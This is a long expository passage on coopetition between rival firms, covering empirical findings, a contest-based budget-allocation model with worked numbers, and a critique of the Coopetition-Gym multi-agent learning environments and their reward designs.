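Researchers cannot assign rivals to work together at random. Firms choose their partners, which can make coopetition look better or worse than it is. A company with strong technology attracts better partners and might have outperformed its industry without them. Other companies seek out a rival because they have fallen behind, as Sony had in flat screens, and a poor result may reflect that weakness.

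Survivorship bias mostly makes cooperation with competitors look better than it is. Partners tend to end alliances that go badly, and failed firms drop out of surveys. The Flemish start-ups in the table benefited from continuous alliances with competitors, but alliances that were already working are more likely to continue.

Some studies compare firms that cooperate with rivals to firms that don't, while others compare alliances between close rivals to alliances between less similar firms. Kim and Parkhe (2009) made the second comparison and found that alliances had worse outcomes the more similar the partners were as competitors. A positive result from the first comparison wouldn't contradict this, because working with a rival may be better than working alone but worse than working with a suitable partner who isn't a rival.

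Whether coopetition pays also depends on where the competitors are and how a firm manages its knowledge. Le Roy, Robert and Lasch (2016) found that French firms innovated more when they cooperated with competitors elsewhere in Europe or in the United States, but not when the competitors were in France. Distant rivals may have more knowledge that is new to a firm, or may compete less directly for its customers. Estrada, Faems and de Faria (2016) found that coopetition helped product innovation among Flemish firms only when they had ways to share knowledge internally as well as formal ways to protect it.

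### How tension feeds on itself

Competing partners have reasons to distrust each other even when their project is going well. The last section described their conflict over who captures the value. Ryan-Charleton and Gnyawali (2025) argue in *Value Creation Tension in Coopetition* that partners also conflict over where to create it. Each wants to create joint value through the common project and firm value in its own business, but work toward one can undermine the other.

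An earlier version, *Value Creation and Tension in Coopetition* (2021), identifies three causes. The two aims compete for the same resources, because an engineer working on phone maker A's own camera is not working on the shared plant. When the partners divide the work, they also lose some of the savings they would get from doing it together on a larger scale. Finally, the partners have to share information for the plant while protecting secrets about their own products.

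The tension then affects how managers think, act and feel, and their response can make the next round better or worse. Suppose B moves two engineers from the plant to a private project. In a vicious cycle, events might go like this:

1. A's managers take the move as a sign that B is losing interest in the plant or preparing to exploit what it has learned.
2. They restrict B's access to technical documents.
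3. The plant produces more faulty components, so it is worth less to both firms.
4. B moves more engineers to its private project, which confirms A's suspicion.

A virtuous cycle can begin with the same two engineers. A's managers ask about the move, and the firms agree on which parts of the process each may keep private. The plant's engineers can then discuss everything else freely. The plant earns more, which gives both firms a reason to commit good people to it, and they have a better record of working together when they next disagree.

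This account plausibly explains how similar ventures can end so differently, and it fits the mixed results above. But Ryan-Charleton and Gnyawali's paper is a conceptual essay. To test the theory, researchers would need to follow the same partners for years and predict in advance which responses lead to which cycle. Otherwise the theory can be made to fit any outcome after the fact.

### Managing the tension

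Le Roy and Czakon describe tension at three levels. Firms disagree over shares and secrets. Within each firm, managers of the joint project compete with colleagues for money and staff. Individual employees have to work closely with people their employer is trying to beat.

Supporters of separation think firms should divide cooperation and competition between different people or activities, because they doubt that one person can handle both. Critics reply that separation moves the conflict inside the firm, where colleagues may see those who work with the rival as traitors.

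The alternative is integration, in which the same people both cooperate and compete. Management Issues' *Managing the challenges of coopetition* describes a study, from 2010 to 2014, of the Logistics Emergency Teams, a group of experts from four leading logistics companies. The researchers concluded that separation strategies do not remove the contradiction between cooperating and competing, and that employees still had to deal with the rest. The four companies probably had less to compete over in emergency work than they would have had with a commercial product, so employees may find integration harder elsewhere.

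Fernandez, Le Roy and Gnyawali (2014) found that successful firms both separate cooperation from competition and integrate them. Le Roy and Fernandez (2015), who studied Astrium and Thales's Yahsat satellite programme, added a third element, co-management. In their account, firms separate the activities at the level of the organisation and rely on individuals to integrate them, but they also need to manage the joint project team together, because employees of both rivals work side by side in it. The case shows how such a team can work, but without a similar programme that the partners ran differently, we can't tell how much the joint management contributed.

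Studies with larger samples have examined general skills and safeguards more than these three arrangements. In a large sample of Swedish firms, Bengtsson, Raza-Ullah and Vanyushyn (2016) found that firms with more coopetition capability, meaning skill at meeting contradictory demands, had less internal tension. Bouncken, Clauß and Fredrich (2016) found that German medical firms were more innovative in their alliances when they used several forms of governance instead of one. However, Mariani (2016) found that the many partners in an Italian tourism event could manage without contracts, though formal coordination was crucial.

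Firms may avoid some of the tension by choosing partners they already know and trust. *Mitigating coopetition tensions* (Efrat, 2022) links prior acquaintance and trust to weaker tension in coopetition that emerges without a deliberate plan. Firms that trust each other may also take on easier projects together, so trust may not fully explain the weaker tension.

### What the field has studied

*Designing, managing and sustaining coopetition* (Konyalıoğlu, Ates and Paton, 2026) identified 16 topics in 2,104 articles from 1996 to 2024, using topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts. The topics fell into three themes: designing coopetition (its context and the partners' motives), managing it (strategy and governance), and sustaining it (relationships, trust and tension).

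Over the three decades, researchers shifted their attention from trust between two partners to larger networks of firms, often connected by digital technology. Konyalıoğlu and colleagues also argue that trust and tension develop together and that tension can help firms learn and adapt, which is close to the idea of a virtuous cycle. But a topic model measures what researchers write about, so it can't establish how often tension helps.

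In 2025, Dagnino and Ritala still listed how coopetition improves performance as one of the field's big questions. There is especially little research on what partners do within a single project. Chiambaretto and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of only one quantitative study of balance in coopetition, by Park and colleagues, and of none that examined how partners split their budgets between the common project and their own advantage.

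## How much effort should a partner spend on appropriation?

Game theory predicts how partners will divide a project budget between joint work and their own advantage. In the simplest model, two partners each spend a quarter of their combined budget on appropriation, no matter who contributed more. Neither can gain by changing only its own spending, but together they lose half the value they could have created.

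### Guns and butter

The model comes from the economics of conflict, which studies people who can either produce things or take what others have produced. According to *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006), Trygve Haavelmo seems to have been the first economist to model this choice, in 1954, but other economists paid almost no attention. Research on the subject began to grow quickly only around 1990, largely through the work of Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman. In a typical model, two parties with no courts or police to protect them each divide their resources between "butter", useful output that either side may end up with, and "guns", the means of seizing and defending it.

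Unlike the two parties in the model, rival phone makers have courts, and a contract can settle many of their possible disputes. But a contract can't easily specify how good the engineers at the joint plant must be or what they may remember afterwards. On those matters, the firms' situation is closer to the model.

Economists model the taking as a contest. A contest success function turns each party's effort into its chance of winning the prize or, if the parties divide the prize, into its share. The most common function for two parties is

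A's share = x_A^m / (x_A^m + x_B^m),

where x_A and x_B are the two efforts and m is the decisiveness of the contest. If A makes 60 percent of the total effort, it gets 60 percent of the prize when m is 1 and 69 percent when m is 2. Garfinkel and Skaperdas attribute the function's popularity largely to its mathematical convenience, and in 2006 they knew of no empirical estimates of such functions.

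In many contests the prize is fixed. *Production Conflict Models* contrasts these with models in which the parties also produce the prize, so a new participant both enlarges it and claims a share. A joint venture is a contest of the second type.

### The budget-allocation model

Chiambaretto and colleagues built their 2020 model of coopetition on this literature. Each firm has set aside a budget for a joint project. All the firms then decide at the same time how much of their budgets to contribute to creating value and how much to keep for appropriation. Let bᵢ be firm i's budget and xᵢ the part it keeps, and let T and X be the totals of these amounts over all n firms. The model has three equations:

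- Value created: V = T − X
- Firm i's share: Aᵢ = Mᵢ · xᵢ / X
- Firm i's profit: πᵢ = V · Aᵢ

Mᵢ is the firm's fixed capacity to appropriate, which includes bargaining power and specialised knowledge. The fraction xᵢ/X is the contest function with m equal to 1. Chiambaretto and colleagues suggest reading it as competition between the finished products, in which a firm that spends more on its own version wins more of the market the project has opened.

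In the model, firms can convert all their resources into money, and one firm's dollar creates as much value as another's. The project has no fixed costs of its own, and every firm knows the size of the total budget. Each dollar contributed creates one dollar of value, though multiplying that value by a constant wouldn't change anyone's choice.

Defining Mᵢ as the firm's fraction of all the partners' capacities makes the Ms add up to 1, which prevents the shares from adding up to 1. Two equal firms would each have an M of one half and receive only a quarter of the pie, leaving half of it unallocated. Because M multiplies a firm's entire profit, it doesn't affect how much the firm spends, and the examples below set it to 1 so that the partners divide the whole pie.

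### Finding the equilibrium

With M equal to 1, a firm's profit is

πᵢ = (xᵢ / X)(T − X) = T · xᵢ / X − xᵢ.

The expression on the right is also the payoff in the basic contest in *The theory of contests*, where parties spend money to win a fixed prize. Here the prize equals the partners' total budget. A firm should keep raising xᵢ until one more dollar of appropriation increases its claim on T by exactly one dollar:

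T(X − xᵢ) / X² = 1.

T and X are the same for every firm, so xᵢ must be too. Replacing X with n times xᵢ gives

xᵢ = (n − 1)T / n².

The pie is then T/n, and each firm receives T/n².

Suppose phone maker A sets aside $70 million for the plant and B sets aside $30 million. Each spends $25 million on appropriation, so A contributes $45 million and B contributes $5 million. The pie is $50 million, instead of the $100 million that full contributions would have produced, and each firm receives $25 million. If A cut its appropriation to $20 million, the pie would grow to $55 million, but A's share would fall to about 44 percent, or $24.4 million. If A raised it to $30 million, its share would rise to about 55 percent, but the pie would shrink to $45 million and A would receive $24.5 million. B would also lose by making either change.

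Both firms would be better off if they agreed to spend only 1 each, since each would then receive 49. But A could break the agreement, spend 10, and take about 81 of a pie of 89. An agreement to spend nothing would be no more stable, because a firm that spent even a little would take nearly everything.

This temptation depends on the contest function. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a function in which shares depend on the difference between the efforts instead of their ratio. Suppose that under this function, spending 10 more than one's partner raises one's share only from 50 to 54 percent. A firm that spent 10 while its partner spent nothing would get 54 percent of 90, or 48.6, less than the 50 it would get by also spending nothing. Both firms would then contribute their whole budgets. The model can therefore predict heavy appropriation or none, depending on how much a small effort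 changes the shares, which is hard to know for a real venture.

### The paradox of power

A brings more than twice as much money as B, but both end up with 25. Hirshleifer called this levelling the paradox of power. An extra dollar of appropriation is worth the same to both firms, so they spend equal amounts on it, and only A has much left to contribute. A contributes 64 percent of its budget and B contributes 17 percent.

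Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the theory in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 subjects and found support for the paradox. The richer side gains on the poorer one, contrary to the paradox, only when the contest is decisive enough, as the same researchers explain in *The Paradox of Power*. In the example, this happens when m is above 1.5. B would then need more than its whole budget of 30 to match A's appropriation, so A gets the larger share.

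The paradox also depends on adding the two contributions together. Chiambaretto and colleagues acknowledge that partners' resources are rarely perfect substitutes and suggest extending the model to complementary resources. Suppose the pie is twice the square root of the product of the two contributions, so that a plant with plenty of money from A and almost none from B produces little. A then receives 29.5 and B receives 16.8. B can no longer free-ride on A's contribution, because the plant also needs B's.

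When partners differ in productivity, Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that the more productive one gets the smaller share. If A and B each have 50, and a dollar from A creates four times as much value as a dollar from B, then A spends 20.8 on appropriation and B spends 41.7, so B gets two-thirds of the pie. A spends less because each dollar it diverts from production shrinks the pie more.

This is hard to reconcile with the added-value view of bargaining, in which the partner the others need most can demand the most. The two differ because nobody in the contest model can leave. A productive firm with a good alternative would threaten to use it, so the contest model probably understates what such a firm would get.

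### A partner with a larger budget

If A raises its budget from 70 to 80, both firms spend more on appropriation:

| Budgets of A and B | Each spends on appropriation | A contributes | B contributes | Pie | Each receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 70 and 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 25 |
| 80 and 30 | 27.5 | 52.5 | 2.5 | 55 | 27.5 |

The last two rows illustrate four of the general results that Chiambaretto and colleagues prove. When a firm's budget grows, it contributes a larger fraction of that budget and earns more, while its partner contributes a smaller fraction of its own and also earns more. B now contributes half as much as before, because the pie is larger and A is spending more to claim it.

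Earlier studies found that a large partner usually lowers a small firm's profit. Chiambaretto and colleagues reply that those studies concentrated on how partners appropriate value and neglected the value that a large partner adds. Both findings could be right. A small firm in the model benefits because it can match its partner's spending on appropriation dollar for dollar, but many real small firms can't hire as many lawyers or product designers as a large one.

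A itself brings 10 more and gets back only 2.5 more. Budgets are fixed in the main model, but in an appendix Chiambaretto and colleagues let each firm choose how much to bring. A firm moves money into the project until the last dollar would earn as much in its private business. With two partners and M equal to 1, the last dollar earns 25 cents in the project, and with three it earns only 11 cents. With two partners, the last dollar would earn a full dollar if each dollar contributed to the plant created four dollars of value, so only a very productive project would attract large budgets from firms with other uses for the money.

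### When a partner runs out of money

The equilibrium formula holds only if every firm's budget covers the amount of appropriation the formula gives for it. With two partners, the smaller budget must be more than a third of the larger one. Budgets of 70 and 30 meet this condition, but budgets of 80 and 20 do not. Below the limit, the smaller firm contributes nothing and spends its whole budget on appropriation.

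The larger firm's best reply changes too. Suppose A has 95 and B has 5. The published formula would still have A spend 25 on appropriation, but because B can spend only 5, A does best by spending about 17. The payoffs are then no longer equal, with A receiving about 60 and B about 17. B still more than triples its money without contributing anything.

### Adding a third partner

A third partner adds money to the total budget but also claims a share of it. With three partners, each receives a ninth of the total instead of a quarter. A and B were receiving 25 each, so they gain only if the total exceeds 225, which requires the newcomer to bring more than 125. In general, for the existing partners to gain, a newcomer must bring more than twice their average budget, however many of them there are. By the same arithmetic, the remaining partners gain when a small member leaves.

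But with a total of 225, the formula requires each partner to spend 50 on appropriation. If A and B had 50 each, they could spend that much only by contributing nothing, and they would gain from a newcomer only if it brought more than 125. With budgets of 70 and 30, B can't spend 50. When each firm makes its best reply within its budget, A gains from any newcomer that brings more than about 83, while B gains only if the newcomer brings more than about 236. A newcomer with 125 would raise A's profit to about 34 and cut B's to about 19, so the two founders would disagree about whether to admit it.

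Chiambaretto and colleagues also conclude that the existing partners contribute more when the newcomer is small enough, which in this example means a budget below 12.5. But this result doesn't hold when partners can't spend more than their budgets. The formula requires a newcomer with a budget of 10 to spend 24.4 on appropriation. If it spends all 10 on appropriation instead, A and B each raise their own appropriation from 25 to 26.8, so they contribute less. The same problem arises with any number of existing partners, because the formula always requires newcomers that small to spend more on appropriation than they have.

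### One stage or two?

Many other models put cooperation and competition in separate stages. In some, firms first invest in research that may benefit both and then compete in the market. Others, such as biform games, reverse the order. As mentioned earlier, Chiambaretto and colleagues object that separating the stages removes the dilemma between creating value and appropriating it.

That isn't true of every two-stage model. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe one in which the parties first divide their resources between guns and butter, then negotiate over the butter. If the talks fail, they fight, which destroys part of the output. The dilemma remains because guns still use up resources that could have made butter.

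The rules of the second stage affect how much the parties spend in the first. Suppose that a breakdown between A and B would destroy half of the pie, and that they negotiate to avoid one and split the savings evenly. They then share half of the pie equally, and only the other half depends on their appropriation. Each spends 16.7 on appropriation instead of 25, the pie is 66.7, and each receives 33.3. They would spend even less on appropriation if a breakdown destroyed more of the pie.

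A single stage seems to describe the situation better when the market decides the shares, as when two firms put the same panels into competing televisions, while two stages are better for partners that will negotiate. In either case, the limited budget creates the dilemma, and the order of moves affects how severe it is.

### Contracts, skill and repetition

A contract can reduce appropriation by fixing how part of the pie will be split. If A and B agreed in advance to split half of the pie evenly and left the rest open, they would again spend 16.7 each. If an enforceable contract fixed their shares of the whole pie, neither would have any reason to spend on appropriation, and the pie would be 100. In practice, a contract can easily divide a venture's dividends, but it can't as easily cover how a partner uses what its engineers learned, so a contract over dividends may redirect appropriation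 toward know-how.

Unequal skill at appropriation can matter in two ways. In the 2020 model, skill is part of M, so a firm with a higher M gets more from the same spending but has no reason to change how much it spends. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a contest function in which skill makes each unit of effort more effective. If the budgets are still 70 and 30, but each dollar B spends on appropriation counts for as much as four of A's, B spends 16.7 and A spends 33.3. The pie is still 50, but B receives 33.3 of it and A only 16.7. So a firm may spend little on appropriation because it is generous or because it is very good at appropriation.

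Partners who play the game repeatedly can punish appropriation. Suppose A and B play every year and split the pie evenly as long as neither spends on appropriation, so each receives 50 a year. A firm that breaks the arrangement takes almost 100 that year but only 25 a year afterward, because its partner responds by returning to the equilibrium of the single game. Keeping the arrangement is worthwhile if each firm values next year's profit at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Each firm must also be able to detect cheating. Chiambaretto and colleagues suggest that future models make appropriation harder to observe than contributions, which would make this punishment less reliable.

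A long future can also make conflict more attractive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas analyse a two-period contest in which the loser of a first-period fight disappears, so the winner no longer has to spend on guns. If the parties value both periods equally and m is 1, they prefer fighting to settling whenever a fight would destroy less than a fifth of what they are fighting over. Firms can rarely eliminate a partner so completely. The closest equivalent is forcing a partner out of the venture, and a firm has more to gain from that if it expects the venture to last.

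## How is a joint venture turned into a game for artificial agents?

Learning agents need a game that assigns a numerical payoff to every combination of choices. To turn a joint venture into such a game, Pant and Yu, researchers at the University of Toronto, start with a diagram of what each partner needs from the other. They convert the diagram into weights between 0 and 1. An agent's weight is the fraction of its partner's payoff that it counts as its own. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) presents a software package of twenty games built with this method. The method makes a venture easy to simulate, but if an agent's weight is close to 1, its total payoff barely falls when its partner takes its money.

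### From a diagram to a weight

The diagrams use i*, a notation Yu introduced in 1995 that software engineers use to map the goals of the people and organisations around a system. Circles stand for actors. An arrow runs from an actor that needs something to the actor that can provide it, and a label names what is needed. In the diagram of S-LCD, Samsung and Sony's joint venture to make panels, one arrow runs from Sony to Samsung for panel-making capacity and another from Samsung to Sony for capital.

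Analysts give each arrow two ratings to show how strong the dependence is. The importance weight, w, measures how much the goal matters to the firm that has it. Managers can set these weights by dividing 100 points among their firm's goals. The criticality, c, measures how hard it would be to replace the partner as a provider. It is 1 if the partner is the only provider and 1/n if there are n equally good ones. Analysts use their judgement for cases in between.

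The interdependence coefficient D is the fraction of a firm's goals, weighted by importance and criticality, that depends on the partner:

D = (sum of w · c over the goals for which the firm needs the partner) / (sum of w over all the firm's goals).

Pant and Yu rate S-LCD as follows:

| Firm | What it needs from its partner | w | c | w · c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | Panel-making capacity | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
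| Sony | Expertise in the new generation of panels | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Sony | Nothing (other goals) | 0.10 | – | 0 |
| Samsung | Capital | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Samsung | Guaranteed purchases of panels | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.245 |
| Samsung | Association with Sony's brand | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Samsung | Nothing (other goals) | 0.10 | – | 0 |

Each firm's weights add up to 1, so D is the sum of the last column, which is 0.86 for Sony and 0.64 for Samsung.

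These figures are less precise than they look. The software uses 0.86 for Sony and 0.64 for Samsung, according to Coopetition-Gym's *Interdependence Module*. But the package's documentation page, *Interdependence Framework*, gives 0.40 for Sony and 0.45 for Samsung in the same venture, because Sony could turn to other suppliers and Samsung could make panels itself. The documentation therefore reverses which firm depends more on the other.

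D also depends on which goals the analysts list. In another of Pant and Yu's examples, an app developer depends heavily on a platform (D = 0.84), while the platform depends only slightly on the developer (0.1). They reach 0.1 by counting only one of the platform's goals, the quality of its apps, which has a weight of 0.5. If the platform's other goals made up the remaining 0.5 and did not depend on this developer, D would be 0.05.

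### What each firm earns

In the basic game, each firm makes one choice, which is how much of its resources to contribute to the venture. For two firms, i and j, firm i's private payoff is

πᵢ = eᵢ − aᵢ + 20 · ln(1 + aᵢ) + αᵢ · 0.65 · √(aᵢ · aⱼ).

- eᵢ is the firm's endowment, the resources it starts with. Both firms have 100 in the S-LCD game, according to Coopetition-Gym.
- aᵢ is its contribution, which can be anything from 0 to its whole endowment.
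- 20 · ln(1 + aᵢ) is the value it creates by itself, where ln is the natural logarithm. The first unit it contributes creates 13.9, and the twentieth creates slightly less than 1.
- 0.65 · √(aᵢ · aⱼ) is the synergy. The square root is the geometric mean of the two contributions, and 0.65 is the strength of the synergy, which Pant and Yu call γ (gamma).
- αᵢ is the firm's bargaining share of the synergy.

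*Value Creation & Complementarity* calculates that if both firms contribute 50, each creates 78.6 by itself and the synergy adds 32.5, for a total of 189.8. If they split the synergy equally, each firm's payoff is 100 − 50 + 78.6 + 16.25, or about 145.

For a given total, the geometric mean is highest when both firms contribute equally. It is 50 for contributions of 50 and 50, 30 for 90 and 10, and 0 for 100 and 0. Pant and Yu describe this as a weakest-link property, since one firm that contributes nothing destroys the synergy for both. But a small contribution produces a disproportionate amount of synergy. If one firm contributes 50 and the other contributes 1, or 2 percent as much, the geometric mean is about 7, which is 14 percent of the synergy the venture would have if both contributed 50.

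Pant and Yu estimate shares of 0.55 for Samsung and 0.45 for Sony from ownership of the plant and each side's bargaining strengths. They fix the shares before the game begins, as a contract might, whereas in the contest model each firm could enlarge its share by spending more on appropriation. In their game, each firm also keeps everything it creates by itself. Pant and Yu acknowledge that this suits a panel factory better than joint research, where partners can't easily tell who created what.

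The last step adds the weight on the partner's payoff. Each agent in the game maximises an integrated utility:

Uᵢ = πᵢ + Dᵢⱼ · πⱼ,

where Dᵢⱼ is how much firm i depends on firm j. Sony therefore maximises its own payoff plus 0.86 times Samsung's, and Samsung maximises its own plus 0.64 times Sony's. Pant and Yu call the Nash equilibrium of this game a coopetitive equilibrium.

### Solving the S-LCD game

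A firm should keep contributing until one more unit brings the firm only as much value as the unit costs, which is 1. Without synergy, one more unit creates 20 / (1 + a) in value, where a is the firm's contribution so far, so the firm stops at a contribution of 19.

Synergy gives each firm a reason to contribute more. When the two contributions are equal, one more unit from either firm raises the synergy by half of 0.65, or 0.325. With equal shares, the firm that contributes the unit receives half of that increase, or 0.1625. It now stops contributing when 20 / (1 + a) falls to 1 − 0.1625, or 0.8375, which happens when its contribution, a, reaches 22.9.

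With the weights included, Sony also counts 0.86 of the 0.1625 that goes to Samsung, and Samsung counts 0.64 of what goes to Sony. The general condition for firm i is

20 / (1 + aᵢ) + 0.325 · (αᵢ + Dᵢⱼ · αⱼ) · √(aⱼ / aᵢ) = 1.

Solving it for both firms at once gives 27.4 for Sony and 26.5 for Samsung. The table compares these results with the contributions that would maximise the sum of the two private payoffs:

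| What each firm maximises | Sony contributes | Samsung contributes | Sum of private payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff, without synergy | 19.0 | 19.0 | 281.8 |
| Own payoff, with synergy | 22.9 | 22.9 | 296.0 |
| Own payoff plus weighted partner payoff | 27.4 | 26.5 | 296.8 |
| Sum of both payoffs | 28.6 | 28.6 | 296.9 |

Pant and Yu report that contributions rise from 19.0 to 26.87, or by 41 percent. The average in the third row is 26.9, so the published equations roughly reproduce this result. Using their unequal shares of 0.55 and 0.45 changes the average by only about 0.1. But their baseline of 19 is what each firm would contribute without any synergy. About half of the increase comes from the synergy, which would also lead a purely selfish firm to contribute more. Compared with selfish partners in the same venture, the weights raise contributions by 18 percent.

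The lower estimates of D, 0.40 and 0.45, would raise the average contribution to about 25, or 32 percent above the baseline, but Coopetition-Gym's documentation lists a 41 percent increase for those values too.

Two of Pant and Yu's other results don't follow from their equations. In one experiment they set γ to 0 to isolate the effect of interdependence, and they report that contributions rose by 52 percent as D went from 0 to 0.9. Without synergy, however, nothing Sony contributes can change Samsung's payoff, so a weight on that payoff can't affect Sony's choice. Both firms should contribute 19 whatever D is, so the experiment must have differed from the published equations.

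Pant and Yu also model what would have happened if Sony had found a second source of panels. They halve the criticality of Samsung's capacity, which lowers Sony's D to 0.61, and raise Sony's share of the synergy from 45 to 51 percent. They report that Sony's contribution rises from 22.9 to 25.3, but 22.9 is the contribution of a firm that puts no weight on its partner's payoff. When the weights are included, Sony's contribution falls from 27.4 to 26.1. Its larger share gives it more reason to contribute, but it also puts less weight on Samsung's payoff, which lowers its contribution by more than the larger share raises it.

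The last column of the table shows that selfish firms in the basic game together earn 296.0, only 0.9 less than the most they could earn, whereas selfish firms in the contest model lost half of the pie. If each firm contributed all 100 of its resources, each would earn about 125 with these payoffs, less than the 148 that a selfish firm earns, although Pant and Yu write that full cooperation leaves everyone better off than the Nash equilibrium by a wide margin. A higher contribution is therefore not always better, even for the two firms together. According to Coopetition-Gym, a contribution below 30 counts as defection in the package's S-LCD game, so even the contributions that maximise the two firms' combined payoff would be defections by that standard.

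The synergy is also smaller than the one Pant and Yu set out to model. They cite industry analyses suggesting that S-LCD created 30 to 40 percent more value than the two firms could have separately with similar investments. At the equilibrium with the weights, the synergy adds only 13 percent to what the firms create by themselves.

### Dependence or altruism?

Pant and Yu argue that a firm gives weight to its partner's payoff out of self-interest rather than altruism, because a firm that depends on its partner needs the partner to succeed. Coopetition-Gym gives the example of a start-up that makes iPhone apps, which can't succeed if Apple's App Store fails. Pant and Yu contrast this with economic models of social preferences, in which concern for others is a psychological trait that researchers have to estimate from people's behaviour. Analysts can instead derive D from the structure of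 a relationship, and D changes when that structure does, as when a firm finds another supplier.

This difference in where the number comes from does not affect the agent's incentives once the number is in the formula. Suppose one programmer trains an agent on its own payoff plus 0.86 of its partner's because the agent depends on the partner, and another uses the same formula to make an agent kind. Both agents receive the same rewards for the same outcomes.

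Suppose Samsung takes 10 from Sony without creating or destroying anything. Sony's private payoff falls by 10, but its utility falls by only 1.4, because it counts 8.6 of Samsung's gain as its own. If Sony depended on Samsung completely, with a D of 1, its utility wouldn't fall at all. So in this model, the more a firm depends on its partner, the less it objects to exploitation. Real dependence doesn't usually have this effect. A tenant depends on a landlord for a home, but the landlord's extra income doesn't make the tenant feel compensated for a rent increase.

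The weight also restrains the firm that takes the money. Taking 10 raises Samsung's utility by only 3.6, so Samsung would spend at most 3.6 on lawyers to get it, while a selfish firm would spend up to 10. Sony would spend at most 1.4 to stop it. Two such agents would waste little on fighting over shares, mainly because the outcome changes neither agent's utility very much.

The formula treats needing a partner's contribution as the same thing as benefiting from that partner's profits. Sony needed Samsung's panels. If Samsung's panel business had been close to failure, higher profits might have helped Sony by keeping the factory open. But once the business was healthy, another 10 in profit for Samsung would have done little for Sony, and nothing if the money came from Sony.

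The private payoff reflects very little of the dependence that D is supposed to measure. If Samsung contributed nothing, Sony could return to a contribution of 19 and earn 140.9, only 5 percent less than the 148.3 it earns at the equilibrium. Yet in the diagram, Samsung is the only provider of the capacity Sony needs. It would be more natural for Sony's own value to fall when Samsung doesn't deliver. Even a purely selfish Sony would then want Samsung to contribute, and it would still object to losing 10.

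A weight on the partner's payoff makes more sense when one firm owns part of the other. Renault bought 36.8 percent of Nissan in 1999, according to Pant and Yu, so an extra 10 in profit at Nissan was worth about 3.7 to Renault's shareholders. They also give shared production, cross-subsidies and shared risks as reasons why one party's welfare may depend on another's payoff. At S-LCD, however, Samsung and Sony shared a factory but not the profits from the rest of their businesses.

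Other social preferences would make an agent resist exploitation more strongly. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model of inequity aversion, which Pant and Yu discuss, describes people who dislike unequal outcomes. Suppose Sony and Samsung start with equal payoffs, and each unit Sony falls behind lowers its utility half as much as losing a unit does. If Samsung takes 10 from Sony, Sony ends up 20 behind, so its utility falls by 10 for the loss and another 10 for the inequality. The same transfer lowers utility by 10 for a selfish agent, 20 for an inequity-averse agent and 1.4 for Pant and Yu's agent. An agent trained on Pant and Yu's reward would therefore have the least reason to learn to defend itself.

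### Twenty games in four groups

Coopetition-Gym extends the S-LCD calculation to repeated games with up to six agents, which last between 40 and 200 rounds in Pant and Yu's main study. In every game, an agent's action is a single number between 0 and its endowment. The twenty games form four groups of five:

| Group | What matters in these games | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Weights and synergy that stay fixed | A supplier at the mercy of a powerful buyer; a platform and four app developers |
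| Trust and reputation | How past conduct affects later payoffs | Two partners rebuilding trust after a crisis; S-LCD |
| Collective action | Whether members leave the work to others | A public good with punishment; the Apache web server project |
| Reciprocity | How agents respond to recent behaviour | An employer and a worker; Apple's App Store |

The supplier game is a version of the hold-up problem in economics. The supplier has already paid for equipment that it can use only for this buyer, so the buyer can demand a larger share of the gains. If the buyer takes too much, it undermines the relationship that produces those gains. In another game in the first group, the agents don't know how strong the synergy is and have to infer it from their earnings. Contributing more helps them find out, but it wastes resources if the synergy is weak.

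Four of the twenty games represent real cases: S-LCD, the Renault–Nissan alliance, Apache and the App Store. Pant and Yu chose the parameters of these games from historical records and scored the simulations against what happened.

By default, each agent can see how much it depends on every other agent, but researchers can hide this information so that agents have to learn it from experience. Researchers can also choose whether agents move at the same time or take turns. The games use standard programming interfaces, so researchers can run existing learning algorithms on them with little extra work. For comparison, the package includes simple strategies, such as contributing the same amount in every round or copying the partner's last move, and seven programs that calculate a benchmark from game theory.

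### Three ways to reward an agent

Coopetition-Gym separates payoffs from rewards. The payoff is what an agent earns in the game, and the reward is the number that its learning algorithm tries to increase. Researchers can choose among three rewards without changing the rules of the game:

- The private reward is the agent's own payoff.
- The integrated reward is its own payoff plus its partners' payoffs, each weighted by D.
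- The cooperative reward is the average payoff of all the agents.

Suppose Samsung can take an action that earns it 10 but costs Sony 12, a combined loss of 2. Samsung's private reward rises by 10, and its integrated reward rises by 10 − 0.64 · 12, or about 2.3. Only its cooperative reward falls, by 1. An agent trained on either of the first two rewards would therefore tend to learn the harmful action. Pant and Yu acknowledge that the integrated reward leaves an incentive to harm a partner whenever the private gain exceeds the partner's weighted loss, and they advise checking for this before using such agents in business.

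In the basic game, the three rewards differ, in effect, only in the weights D. The private reward is the integrated reward with every D set to 0. The cooperative reward leads to the same choices as setting every D to 1, because dividing the total by the number of agents doesn't change which action is best. In the other groups, the integrated reward can also include terms for trust, loyalty or reciprocity, so switching to it may change more than the weights.

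Comparing the three shows whether an algorithm does well because of the game or because of the reward. If one algorithm beats another under the private reward but loses to it under the cooperative one, a study that used only one reward would give a misleading ranking. The raw rewards aren't directly comparable, so researchers have to look at the payoffs to find out whether the firms are better off. At the S-LCD equilibrium, for example, Sony's private payoff is 148, but its integrated reward is 276 because the reward includes most of Samsung's payoff.

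The cooperative reward also removes the game's mixed motives, because every agent receives the same reward. It is useful for comparison, but cooperation under it shows only that the agents can coordinate.

### How it differs from earlier games

Earlier researchers had placed learning agents in games with mixed motives. Many of these games take place in grid worlds, simple two-dimensional maps on which agents move from square to square. Gathering extends the prisoner's dilemma over time, and Wolfpack does the same for the stag hunt, in which agents do best by cooperating if they can trust each other to do so. Later games include Cleanup, in which agents have to provide a public good, and Harvest, in which they can exhaust a shared resource. Melting Pot is a collection of dozens of grid-world scenarios for evaluating agents in populations.

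An agent in a grid world such as Harvest sees an image and chooses small movements. Nobody tells it which movements amount to cooperation, so it has to discover a cooperative strategy for itself. An agent in Coopetition-Gym receives a list of numbers and chooses how much to contribute. It has much less to discover, but researchers can calculate the equilibrium of a basic game by hand, as above, and compare it with what the agents learn. If agents in Harvest exhaust the resource, it is harder to tell whether they had an incentive to do so or failed to learn a better strategy.

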